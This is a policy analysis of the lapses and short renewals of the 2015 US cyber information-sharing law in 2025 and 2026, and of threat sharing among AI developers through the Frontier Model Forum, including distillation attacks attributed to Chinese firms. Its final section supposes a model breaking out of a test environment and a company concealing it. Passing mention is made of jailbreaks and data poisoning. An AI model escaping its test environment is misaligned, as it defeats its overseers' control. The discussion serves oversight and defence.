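The indicator counts for 2019 and 2020 deserve extra caution because DHS OIG tried to verify them and could not. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases. In 2018, when the AIS office was short-staffed, they had lost the dashboard that produced such reports, so they had to ask a contractor to query the system. They showed the reviewers two diagrams of the same archive with data flowing in different directions. They also said that AIS could not confirm how many of the indicators were distinct.

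Agencies did not necessarily take in more information when the AIS supply grew. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) is the latest of the reports that seven agencies' inspectors general produce together every two years. It shows that the Justice Department received 184,310 indicators and defensive measures through AIS in 2023 and 123,172 indicators in 2024, the year the AIS total rose almost tenfold. The Energy Department's intake rose by about half, to 274,972, equal to 5% of the federal collection. Agencies may have had good reasons to filter out the rest, but the AIS total is still a poor measure of how much information anyone used.

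### What recipients made of the data

DHS OIG made much the same complaint in 2020 and 2022. Participation and volume had grown, but most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. A security team can't tell from an internet address alone whether an attacker is still using it or gave it up months ago. If the address now belongs to an innocent business, blocking it harms the business without stopping an attack. Participants also complained that the public collection contained items already known to be harmless, and CISA responded by improving its list of items that AIS should never distribute.

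Early versions of AIS had few fields for background details, and some of those were restricted or optional. The 2022 upgrade added fields, but complaints continued. The Commerce Department told its inspector general that many indicators lacked context or enough information to show whether they were still relevant. The department bought outside software to fill the gaps. The Treasury's security centre said information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The centre chose not to connect to AIS and instead took DHS's indicators from AlienVault, a commercial aggregator.

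CISA officials told DHS OIG that recipients were bothered more by the difficulty of sorting the indicators than by their volume. A hospital, for example, wants indicators of the threats most likely to affect hospitals, and some security devices can store only a limited number. Contributing indicators was also hard, because smaller organisations could describe an attack in an email but lacked the staff to convert the description into STIX, and many commercial security products did not fully support the latest version of the standard.

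This evidence comes from a small number of people. DHS OIG heard from eight participants for its 2022 review. For the 2025 review, it approached 135 and received ten replies, all from private organisations. Those it interviewed said AIS was useful and effective, but organisations that dislike a free service tend to leave it and are unlikely to answer questions about it afterwards. DHS OIG's finding that CISA shared indicators in a timely and adequate way rests on a sample of 17 unclassified indicators and defensive measures a year.

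Lack of context would be a bigger problem for AI developers. A firewall can use a server address without context, but a misuse report on how a group worded its requests to a model is mostly context. A format built for addresses and file fingerprints would lose much of it. An exchange among AI developers would also have few contributors, so it could lose much of its content if one left, as happened when the federal agency left in 2022.

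### The argument over the Act's value

Supporters of renewal can point to the rise in indicators from 1.7 million in 2017 to 10.3 million in 2024. GAO concluded in July 2025 that policies and actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others, and noted that the Act had led to automated tools such as AIS. It also said that organisations outside the government had no readily available way to share before the Act, which overlooks the ISACs. GAO relied heavily on the inspectors general, whose task was largely to check whether agencies had followed the Act's procedures, so its conclusion is better supported on compliance than on results.

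Supporters also credit the Act with helping the country respond to major intrusions. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network management software. DHS OIG cites this as a case of valuable sharing, because indicators from the attack led CISA and a military cyber unit to analyse variants of the malware and trace their origins. The case shows that shared indicators can matter a great deal, but it does not establish that these indicators came through AIS or that companies would have withheld them without legal protection.

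In June 2026, the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argued against the Act in response to Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable, who had urged Congress to renew it as a basis for defending against AI-assisted attacks. The group cited the 65% fall in participation since 2020 and the dependence on one platform as evidence that the Act had failed to expand sharing. It also called the legal obstacles to sharing a myth, because the federal antitrust authorities had long held that properly designed exchanges of technical data were lawful. In its view, the real barrier was that government clearing houses did not deliver useful information in time.

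The group preferred direct arrangements between companies. Its example was Project Glasswing, in which the AI developer Anthropic gave security firms and other defenders access to its Mythos model so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

The inspectors general's findings largely support the group's criticism of AIS. The group's claim about antitrust is weaker, because the authorities' view does not bind private plaintiffs. The Justice Department also told its inspector general that some companies still believed sharing threat information could raise antitrust problems, and that some feared trouble with regulators if they cooperated with law enforcement. Such concerns will make a company hesitate even if they are mistaken. But they also count against the supporters' case, because the Act had offered an antitrust exemption and limits on regulators for nearly a decade, and some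 companies either did not know about these protections or were not convinced by them.

Supporters reply that private channels also depend on the Act. On 1 November 2026 a coalition of 35 industry groups warned that how quickly defenders share information depends on the legal certainty the Act provides, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The Act's text partly supports them, since its main protections extend to private exchanges. These protections could cover Project Glasswing if the partners told one another about the flaws they found.

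The success of private channels is therefore no evidence either way about whether companies need the Act, unless supporters can show that companies would share less without it.

### Whether anyone can measure reliance on the law

The AIS figures cannot settle that question. The Act's main protections stayed in place from 2016 to 2024 while the traffic rose and fell by millions, so the law alone cannot explain the swings. They came largely from a few big suppliers joining or leaving, and could have occurred whether or not companies cared about the legal protections.

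AIS does not capture all of the government's sharing. The FBI sends companies written alerts and holds briefings. The Energy Department runs a programme that collects indicators from devices at the edges of networks and passes them to industry. In May 2024 the Treasury launched a separate feed for financial institutions, designed around the threats they face. CISA used to send classified indicators, 2,315 of them in 2023, to a small number of critical infrastructure companies, but it closed that service because the results did not justify the cost. An agency might move from AIS to one of these routes without sharing any less.

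Sharing between companies is even harder to count. A company does not have to say it is relying on the Act when it warns a competitor, and it has no reason to tell CISA. Monitoring leaves even less of a record, because a company could rely on the Act to monitor for years without sending anyone an indicator. Industry values the Act partly because it protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

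Court records would show only some uses of the liability protection. If a customer sued a bank for sharing an indicator and a judge dismissed the case under the Act, there would be a ruling. But the protection works best when it deters customers from suing, which leaves no ruling. A short list of cases could mean that the Act had deterred lawsuits or that few people would have sued anyway. The second explanation is plausible, because before the Act passed, the Congressional Research Service judged some of the legal risks to be more theoretical than actual.

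Congress required the joint reports to give the number of times, according to the Attorney General, that federal agencies used shared information to prosecute the crimes listed in the Act. Justice Department officials told the Intelligence Community OIG that they do not track this number. They said they could not credit a case solely to information shared under the Act, because evidence often comes from several sources.

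Senior prosecutors who review computer intrusion cases generally could not recall the government using information shared under the Act as evidence. This only partly addresses the concern of privacy groups that the Act would feed criminal investigations, because an indicator can start an investigation without ever appearing in court. The groups were also worried about leak and espionage cases, which other prosecutors may handle.

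CISA officials, who know the system well, told DHS OIG in 2025 that the number of indicators would probably fall if the Act expired. But this was a forecast, and it could have looked correct if a single large contributor had left for a reason unrelated to the expiry.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, also draws on expert opinion. According to Bureaucracy Times, it reports experts' concern that uncertainty over liability is a major reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily. One of its 16 policy options is long-term liability protection for sharing. GAO also notes that the Act predates generative AI, which makes AI-specific threats difficult to report. Companies may therefore be reluctant because they doubt that the Act covers what they know about AI, or because Congress keeps renewing it for only a few months at a time. A long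 extension would help with the short renewals but would not resolve doubts about what the Act covers.

A survey could help show how much sharing depended on the Act by asking company lawyers which exchanges they had approved but would have blocked without it, though their answers would still be guesses. The lapses of 2025 and 2026 came closer to a test. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange threat data, said in October 2026 that he had not seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension.

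## The lapses of 2025 and 2026

The 2015 Act reached the expiry date set by Senator Flake's amendment on 30 September 2025, before Congress had agreed on a renewal. Over the next fourteen months, the Act lapsed twice and Congress renewed it three times, each time for less than eight months. During the lapses, companies had to decide whether to keep sharing information without the Act's protections, and their behaviour is some evidence of how much those protections mattered.

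The House had passed a stopgap funding bill in September 2025 that included an extension of the Act, but the Senate did not pass it, and the federal government shut down on 1 October. The law that ended the shutdown on 12 November revived the Act only until 30 January 2026. The Act lapsed again during a partial shutdown. President Trump signed a spending package on 3 February that renewed it until 30 September, according to Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* ("CISA 2015" is a common name for the Act). On 2 September, before the Act could lapse again, Trump signed another stopgap that extended it until 11 December, according to Keller (2026), in *Trump and the outgoing Congress face a Dec. 11 deadline*.

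| Period | Status of the Act | How the period began |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force | Congress passed the Act |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed | The original term ended as the government shut down |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | Congress passed the law that ended the shutdown |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed | The first renewal ran out during a partial shutdown |
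| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force | Congress passed a full-year spending package |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force | Congress passed a stopgap in September |

In early December 2026, the Act was days from expiring again. Congressional negotiators were discussing another stopgap to fund the government until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Every renewal so far has been part of a funding law, so the next one, if there is one, probably will be too.

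### What ended and what survived

If the bank from the earlier example had found its phishing email on 2 October 2025, it could still have warned a rival bank, but without the permission that overrides the Wiretap Act, the antitrust exemption or the right to have a lawsuit promptly dismissed. A report to CISA would have lacked the Act's FOIA exemption and its limits on how regulators could use the report. Pre-2015 law would have applied, and the bank's main reassurance would have been the antitrust authorities' 2014 policy statement and the Justice Department's paper on stored messages.

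The lapse also removed the Act's permission for companies to monitor their own networks. Companies can hardly suspend that monitoring for six weeks, though they can delay warnings to competitors until Congress acts.

AIS did not have to shut down. DHS was already building it under other powers before Congress passed the Act, so the Congressional Research Service thought expiry might not affect the system's technical side. Companies could keep sending indicators through it, but with less legal protection.

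Information that companies shared before the lapse stayed protected. Under its expiry clause, the Act continues to apply to authorised actions taken before the expiry date and to information obtained through them. If a journalist had asked CISA in October for an indicator that a bank sent in September, the FOIA exemption would still have covered it.

The clause is less clear about information that was passed on after the expiry date. An ISAC might have received the bank's indicator on 29 September and forwarded it to members on 2 October. The indicator came from a protected exchange, which suggests that the Act still covered it. But DHS and DOJ treat each transmission as a separate act of sharing, and the ISAC forwarded the indicator after the Act had expired. A cautious ISAC would have assumed that the second transmission was unprotected.

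### Whether the renewals were retroactive

The renewals probably covered the gaps, though Congress never said so explicitly. The November law kept the Act's text and only replaced "September 30, 2025" in the expiry clause with a later date. Read literally, that gives the Act one continuous term, with no gap in October. Another section of the same law treats the period it covers as having begun on 1 October 2025. Congress also specified a different result where it wanted one. It renewed an unrelated provision of the criminal code with a proviso that the renewal "shall not apply retroactively", and the section on the 2015 Act has no such proviso.

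The February renewal worked in much the same way. It changed only the expiry date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026). The amended clause, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §1510* (2026), sets a single term from 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2026. Brown, of the law firm Wiley, says the Act was renewed "retroactively from its original September 30, 2025 expiration".

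During the first lapse, Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, introduced a bill that would have expressly made the liability protections retroactive, but Congress did not pass it. Somebody suing over a disclosure in October 2025 could argue against retroactive protection on the ground that Congress had explicit language available and chose not to use it. A court might also be reluctant to cancel a claim that had already arisen. The text of the renewals seems to merit more weight than the failed bill, but a company's lawyers could not have known in October what that text would be.

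Retroactive protection also cannot repair everything. It can defeat a lawsuit filed later, but documents that an agency has already released remain public, and regulators still know what they have read.

### Predictions and what people observed

Many people expected the first lapse to do serious damage. A week into it, the law firm Goodwin warned clients in *CISA 2015 Lapses With Reauthorization Uncertain* (2025) that the expiry could undermine the foundation of cooperation between companies and the government. The Congressional Research Service went further, writing that the exchange of threat information between companies, and even the market for security services, "may collapse" without the Act's authorisations. The Act affects that market because it permits security firms to monitor customers' networks. The May 2026 version of the report still contained this warning, although no such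 collapse had occurred during either lapse.

About a month into the first lapse, Nick Andersen, who ran CISA's cybersecurity division, told a reporter that sharing between industry and the government was "holding steady right now," according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). Andersen gave no figures, and as an official he had some reason to say that companies still trusted his agency. But he also wanted Congress to renew the Act for ten years, and reporting a decline would have helped that case, so his answer is more credible than the same answer from an opponent of the law. He credited CISA's reputation and its long-standing tools for working with companies, but he was less confident about what would happen in longer conversations with technology suppliers after the shutdown.

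Other accounts agree with his. *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, said that sharing continued but companies had to reassess the risks of what they were doing. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the true effect on data sharing "appears to have been limited".

In published advice, law firms mostly recommended that companies review their sharing rather than stop it. Mayer Brown suggested that companies evaluate their practices while the Act was out of force. After the second lapse, Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) to revisit their sharing agreements and check whether they had another legal basis for them. Such reviews take time, and some companies may have shared less, or more slowly, without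 leaving any information-sharing exchange. No public figures would show whether this happened.

Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, who was speaking about the longest period, had seen little change in sharing by October 2026. But he also told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the Act's uncertain status may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from expanding what they shared. The Alliance's members sell security products and joined to exchange data, so they are among the companies least likely to stop sharing.

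### What a six-week lapse can show

A lapse looks like a natural experiment because the legal protection disappears while the companies and attackers stay the same. If companies shared only because the law protected them, sharing should have fallen in October 2025, but by all accounts it did not fall much.

This inference is weak because companies had good reason to expect the protection back. A House committee had unanimously approved a renewal in September, the White House supported one, and in October senators proposed to cover the gap retroactively. Most observers expected Congress to restore the law eventually, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA 2015 Lapse Leaves US Cybersecurity Exposed*. Even a company that valued the protections highly might have kept sharing for a few weeks because it assumed Congress would backdate them, so steady sharing does not show that companies placed little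 value on the protections.

The six weeks to November were also too short for companies to learn from experience whether sharing had become legally dangerous. A customer who objects to a disclosure has to find out about it, hire a lawyer and file a suit. Also, once a company has connected its systems to an ISAC or to AIS, indicators keep flowing until somebody decides to turn them off. Nathaniel Jones, a former CISA section chief who now works for the security company Darktrace, predicted harm only if the law stayed lapsed "for a lengthy period", and neither lapse was long enough to test that prediction.

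The second lapse provides almost no further evidence about the effects of a lapse, because it ran only from a Saturday to a Tuesday and the House had already passed a bill that included an extension.

The first lapse coincided almost exactly with a government shutdown, and CISA was also short of staff and money. Daniel said that CISA issued fewer alerts in the year after the Act first expired. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which catalogues software flaws, also began adding context to only some of the flaws it lists. He blamed both changes on reduced staffing and budgets. If sharing with the government had dropped sharply in October, it would have been hard to tell whether companies feared lawsuits or had fewer officials to talk to. But these pressures would have reduced sharing, so they cannot explain why it held up.

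Nobody appears to have published weekly counts for the period. The AIS totals would be weak evidence even if they covered it, because a single large contributor can shift them.

The lapses are strong evidence against the prediction that established sharing would collapse as soon as the protections ended. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a permanent repeal, and weakest about exchanges that did not exist yet. An established group already has contracts, technical connections and some trust between the people involved, whereas a new group has to persuade each member's lawyers to approve the arrangement, and they may ask what happens when the Act expires in ten weeks. Daniel's remark about new entrants therefore matters for AI developers, who have little established sharing to rely on. However, it was one person's tentative impression, and he did not name any organisation that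 had stayed out.

### Why a popular law kept expiring

The Act had few open opponents in 2025. In April, Peters and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced a bill to extend it for ten years without changes. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved a similar extension in its annual bill in July. In September the House Homeland Security Committee voted 25 to 0 for a bill by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino of New York, according to Mondaq's *CISA 2015 Congress Faces Sept 30 Deadline to Reauthorize Vital Cybersecurity Law* (2025). Garbarino's bill would extend the Act through 2035 with some changes and keep its privacy protections.

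The main obstacle to renewal was Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. His 2015 amendment concerned privacy agreements, but in 2025 he wanted any long-term renewal to bar federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He told Roll Call that his new amendment would stop the government from "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters", and that he would support a long-term renewal if Congress adopted it.

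Paul's demand comes from his anger at CISA. During the Biden administration the agency tried to influence how social media companies moderated posts, including posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters accuses Paul of conflating the agency with the Act, which has the same initials. Peters's second bill, with the retroactive protection, would rename the law the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act. Garbarino's bill would also rename it.

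Peters has the stronger argument on the substance. The Act's definition of a threat already excludes protected speech, and a false post about a vaccine is not a cyber threat indicator. Letting the Act expire therefore does not stop an official from calling a social media company. But even if the two subjects are unconnected, Paul can hold up the Act to press for the speech law he wants, because his colleagues want the Act.

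In 2025, Paul, the committee's chairman, cancelled a meeting at which Peters expected members to take up a renewal. Peters and his colleagues then repeatedly asked on the Senate floor for a quick voice vote on a ten-year extension. The Senate can pass a bill that way only if no senator objects, and Paul objected each time.

Paul's opposition explains why the Act got no long renewal, but it does not fully explain the lapses. Supporters instead attached short extensions to funding bills, which tied the Act to disputes over government spending. Both lapses came when those disputes ended in a shutdown.

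### The defence bill

Supporters also tried to renew the law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill is usually attached to it, so the committee's ten-year renewal could plausibly have become law that way in 2025. But negotiators left the renewal out of the compromise text they published on 7 December, as Mondaq's *Cyber Protections Set To Advance In Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025) reported. The House passed that text by 312 to 112 three days later.

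They tried again the next year with Section 1706 of the House's defence bill for 2027, which would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The House passed the $1.15 trillion bill on 22 July 2026 by 216 to 212, a margin that reflects disagreement over the bill as a whole much more than over information sharing. Eight days earlier, a motion to begin debate on the Senate's version had failed by 50 to 46, with 60 votes needed. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, cited the president's military actions involving Iran and the size of the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

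On 1 November, a coalition of 35 industry groups wrote to Congress to ask the negotiators to keep Section 1706 in the final text. The negotiators were still working on that text in November.

News organisations projected that Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, which would end Paul's chairmanship in January 2027. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the committee's next most senior Democrat, co-sponsored Peters's original ten-year bill. Paul could still object to a voice vote as an ordinary senator, so supporters would need floor time or another large bill. Any current bill that Congress does not pass by January will have to start again.

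### The effect of the sunset clause

There is a reasonable case for making a law like this expire. Critics in 2015 worried about privacy and prosecutions, and a deadline forces Congress to review how the law has worked. Technology also changes, and a commentator in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2025) argued that a permanent statute could lock in rules "that no longer fit the landscape".

The deadline did prompt some of this work. Garbarino's committee drafted changes, and Section 1706 would update the Act for AI. But none of these revisions had become law by November 2026. The first two renewals changed only the expiration date, because it is hard to renegotiate definitions in a funding bill when a shutdown is approaching. Congress had neither revised the Act nor made it stable. Daniel proposes renewing the Act as it stands for a medium term, so that lawmakers have time to update it.

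The sunset clause also shifted the burden of winning votes from Paul to the Act's supporters. If the Act had been permanent, Paul would have needed majorities in both chambers to pass his speech provision, but because it was expiring, he only had to block its renewal. Supporters had to overcome his opposition every few months. Anyone else able to delay the bill could have done the same over any other grievance.

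The choice of expiry date made this worse. The Act expired on 30 September, the last day of the government's financial year, when funding for much of the government also runs out. Companies lost their legal protection on the same night that many of the officials they report to faced furlough.

Short renewals are especially a problem for new programs, because companies can't sensibly plan several years of participation around a protection that may expire in December. In July 2026, industry associations told House leaders that a lapse would put at risk Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for AI-related software flaws, according to Federal News Network.

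An AI sharing law could keep the review without repeating these problems. Congress could require a report and a committee hearing after five years while leaving the protections in place. If it wanted an expiry date, it could end the government's powers to use the information a year or two before the companies' protections. It could also state in advance that any renewal covers sharing during a gap. The 2015 Act's rule that earlier sharing stays protected is worth copying in any case, because without it a company sending a report would have to worry that Congress might let its protection lapse years later.

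## Sharing among AI developers through the Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already share some threat information without a statute written for them. Since March 2025, six large companies have had a private agreement to exchange information about attacks on their models and about the models' dangerous abilities. Such an agreement can set who sees a report and what they may do with it, but it can't block a customer's lawsuit, exempt a document from FOIA or bind an antitrust court. The companies' experience therefore gives some idea of how much AI developers share without the 2015 Act's protections.

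### The 2025 agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023 with a joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*. Amazon and Meta have since joined. One of the forum's original tasks was to build secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks.

It started informally. When Anthropic published several ways to get around models' safeguards, and when OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum made sure that researchers at the other companies heard about them. Meanwhile it spent about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers working out what a formal arrangement could cover. All the members then signed one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three categories:

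- **Vulnerabilities and flaws** that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. Examples are jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who may be responsible, how the attack works and any cyber threat indicators.
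- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, hacking, or acting autonomously.

Only members may receive the information, and they may use it only for listed purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, all tied to safety or security. Suppose Anthropic finds a jailbreak that also works on Google's model. Google may train its model to resist the jailbreak, add it to its safety tests and search its own traffic for people using it. Google may not use what it learns about Anthropic's model to plan a competing product, because product planning isn't on the list.

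The limits on use also make the exchange easier to defend under antitrust law, since they keep it away from prices and commercial plans. The 2015 Act similarly requires recipients to obey a sender's lawful restrictions, but Forum members can rely only on their contract. The contract's full text isn't public. One participant in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, pointed out that outsiders therefore can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

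By February 2026, members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also drew on the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about subjects such as biology or hacking that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. In May it reported that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it did not describe the improvements.

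The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three publications on information sharing, and none of them gives the number of reports, the number of companies that contributed or an example of an attack that sharing stopped. The AIS figures were a poor measure of useful sharing, but they let outsiders discover that one company was supplying most of the indicators. Nobody outside the Forum can check whether all six members contribute or one supplies nearly all the reports. It is sensible to keep a collection of working jailbreaks secret because attackers could use it, but an annual count of reports would probably be of little use to them.

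### The distillation campaigns

The best public evidence about sharing between AI developers concerns distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In a distillation attack, a company sends huge numbers of requests to a rival's model, against the rival's terms, and trains its own model on the answers.

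In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later attributed a larger campaign, from May to July 2026, to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

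| Accused developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Accusation published | Response to reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 | No reply before Fox News published |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 | No reply before Fox News published |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 | No reply before Fox News published |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | September 2026 | No immediate reply |

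Anthropic's September report accused seven China-based developers in all, including Xiaomi and Zhipu, according to CyberScoop. The Chinese government has responded more bluntly than the companies. After a White House memo in April 2026 described "industrial-scale" distillation by entities mainly based in China, the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

A single request in one of these campaigns can look harmless, such as Anthropic's example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The company became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It then looked for links between the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised bursts, and technical data attached to Moonshot's requests matched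 the public profiles of senior staff. During MiniMax's campaign, Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Google and OpenAI also disclosed distillation attacks in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reported that OpenAI had long accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, but without the detailed explanation that Anthropic gave.

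The counts in the table are Anthropic's own, and the company had reasons to publicise them. Its February post argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said the company couldn't precisely measure how much the campaigns had improved the Chinese models, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

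Three US agencies have since backed the general accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names all four companies in the table, along with StepFun and Z.AI, and describes attacks on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. At least one of its dates is wrong, though. The agencies say DeepSeek was distilling Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September. I would trust the advisory more on who carried out the attacks than on the details.

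### Sharing about distillation, and the limits antitrust fears set

A developer under attack sees only part of a campaign. The Chinese companies spread their requests across several American models, cloud platforms and resellers, partly so that no single company would notice. One network of resellers managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. If OpenAI bans a group of accounts and tells Anthropic which payment cards they used, Anthropic can look for the same cards among its own customers. Similar comparisons have already helped Anthropic attribute some of the February campaigns, because industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

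Anthropic said in February that it was giving technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" under antitrust law even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it at all, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), prepared for a House hearing on 4 June, he also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share.

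The distinction between identifying and countering distillation makes some legal sense. Companies that share a list of suspicious accounts can each still decide what to do about them. If the companies agreed to cut off the same reseller, or to demand the same identity checks from every customer, they would be jointly deciding whom to serve and on what terms. A reseller they cut off could call that a boycott.

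The *Just Security* article is by people who helped develop the 2026 bill that would exempt such cooperation from antitrust law, so they have a stake in showing that the fear is real. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to NDTV Profit. He was talking about safety in general, and one company's lawyers may accept a risk that another's will not. His statement makes it hard to argue that antitrust law prevents all cooperation, but it doesn't contradict Meserole's account of the distillation talks.

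Legal caution is a problem here because the information goes out of date quickly. MiniMax took only a day to change its target. If developers have to wait for a lawyer's review before sharing information, it may describe accounts that the attacker has already abandoned. The Treasury's security centre similarly complained of receiving CISA's information weeks late.

Even with legal clearance, the companies would have to decide what to send. CNAS has suggested account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and "hashed" prompts. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that lets a company check whether it has received the same prompt without seeing the original. But an ordinary hash changes completely if the attacker changes one word, and Anthropic's attackers varied their prompts. A description of the pattern would be more useful, though harder to exchange by machine.

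The prompts can contain other people's private information. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live customer conversations, some containing sensitive information, through Claude. Those customers may not have known that an American company was receiving their messages. Under the 2015 Act, a company would have to remove any personal details it knows are unrelated to a threat before it shares the prompts. The Forum's published documents don't mention a similar rule.

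### Developers outside the Forum

The agencies' advisory lists Grok models among those that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled, but Grok's developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), is not a member of the Forum. No startups or smaller developers are members either, so they currently have the least access to other developers' warnings. They are also the least able to pay lawyers to review each exchange, so they have the most to gain from a clear rule.

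The forum's membership extends beyond the companies best known for their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large cloud platforms that sell access to AI models, so they may see traffic that a developer can't. The resellers and services that combine many models are not members, but the agencies want information from them included too.

In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other advanced AI developers. In May it was still working on this. In June Meserole, who heads the Forum, advised Congress to strengthen existing channels, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions. His argument is reasonable, but strengthening existing channels does little for a company that has no such relationships.

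Letting more companies in involves a trade-off. Six members with similar problems can agree on a narrow purpose and get to know one another's security teams. Each new member makes a leak more likely and gives the others another competitor to worry about.

### Why companies share less about their own models' failures

Distillation attacks are unusually easy for competitors to share information about. The developers are all victims, and a model trained on Claude's answers competes with OpenAI and Google as well as with Anthropic. A company that reports an attack admits that fraudulent accounts got past its checks, but it can blame an outsider. The company may also have few other remedies. Distillation often breaches a developer's terms of service, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks a trade secret claim is very unlikely to succeed against the attacks as the developers describe them.

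The companies had a strong common interest but still avoided discussing countermeasures, probably in part because they feared legal consequences. An antitrust exemption might make a noticeable difference in a case like this, but it would help less where companies have commercial reasons to stay silent.

Stopping distillation partly serves the public, because a distilled model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and criminals can download it if its developer releases it openly. The companies also want to protect their lead. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that efforts against distillation should favour measures, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor for misuse, that also help against other threats. She also warned that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information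 about risks.

Her warning applies especially to model behaviour reports, which expose faults in a developer's own product and may reveal how it trains its models. The Forum's agreement appears to allow these reports, because a model that ignores its limits has a flaw that compromises its safety, and "model autonomy" is on the list of concerning capabilities. But the Forum has not published any requirement that members report anything, and a company could tell the others that its model is able to break out of a test environment without mentioning that it already has. The Forum's examples of flaws and threats mostly involve people attacking or tricking a model. None of the exchanges it has described publicly is clearly a report of a model misbehaving on its own.

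Private channels may make these reports somewhat easier. The same online discussion of the Forum suggested that a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers tell other developers about a safety problem that they would not want published. The Forum cautions that companies will limit what they share if taking part exposes them to mandatory reporting rules. It thinks voluntary exchange is better for near misses and early warning signs that fall short of a reportable incident.

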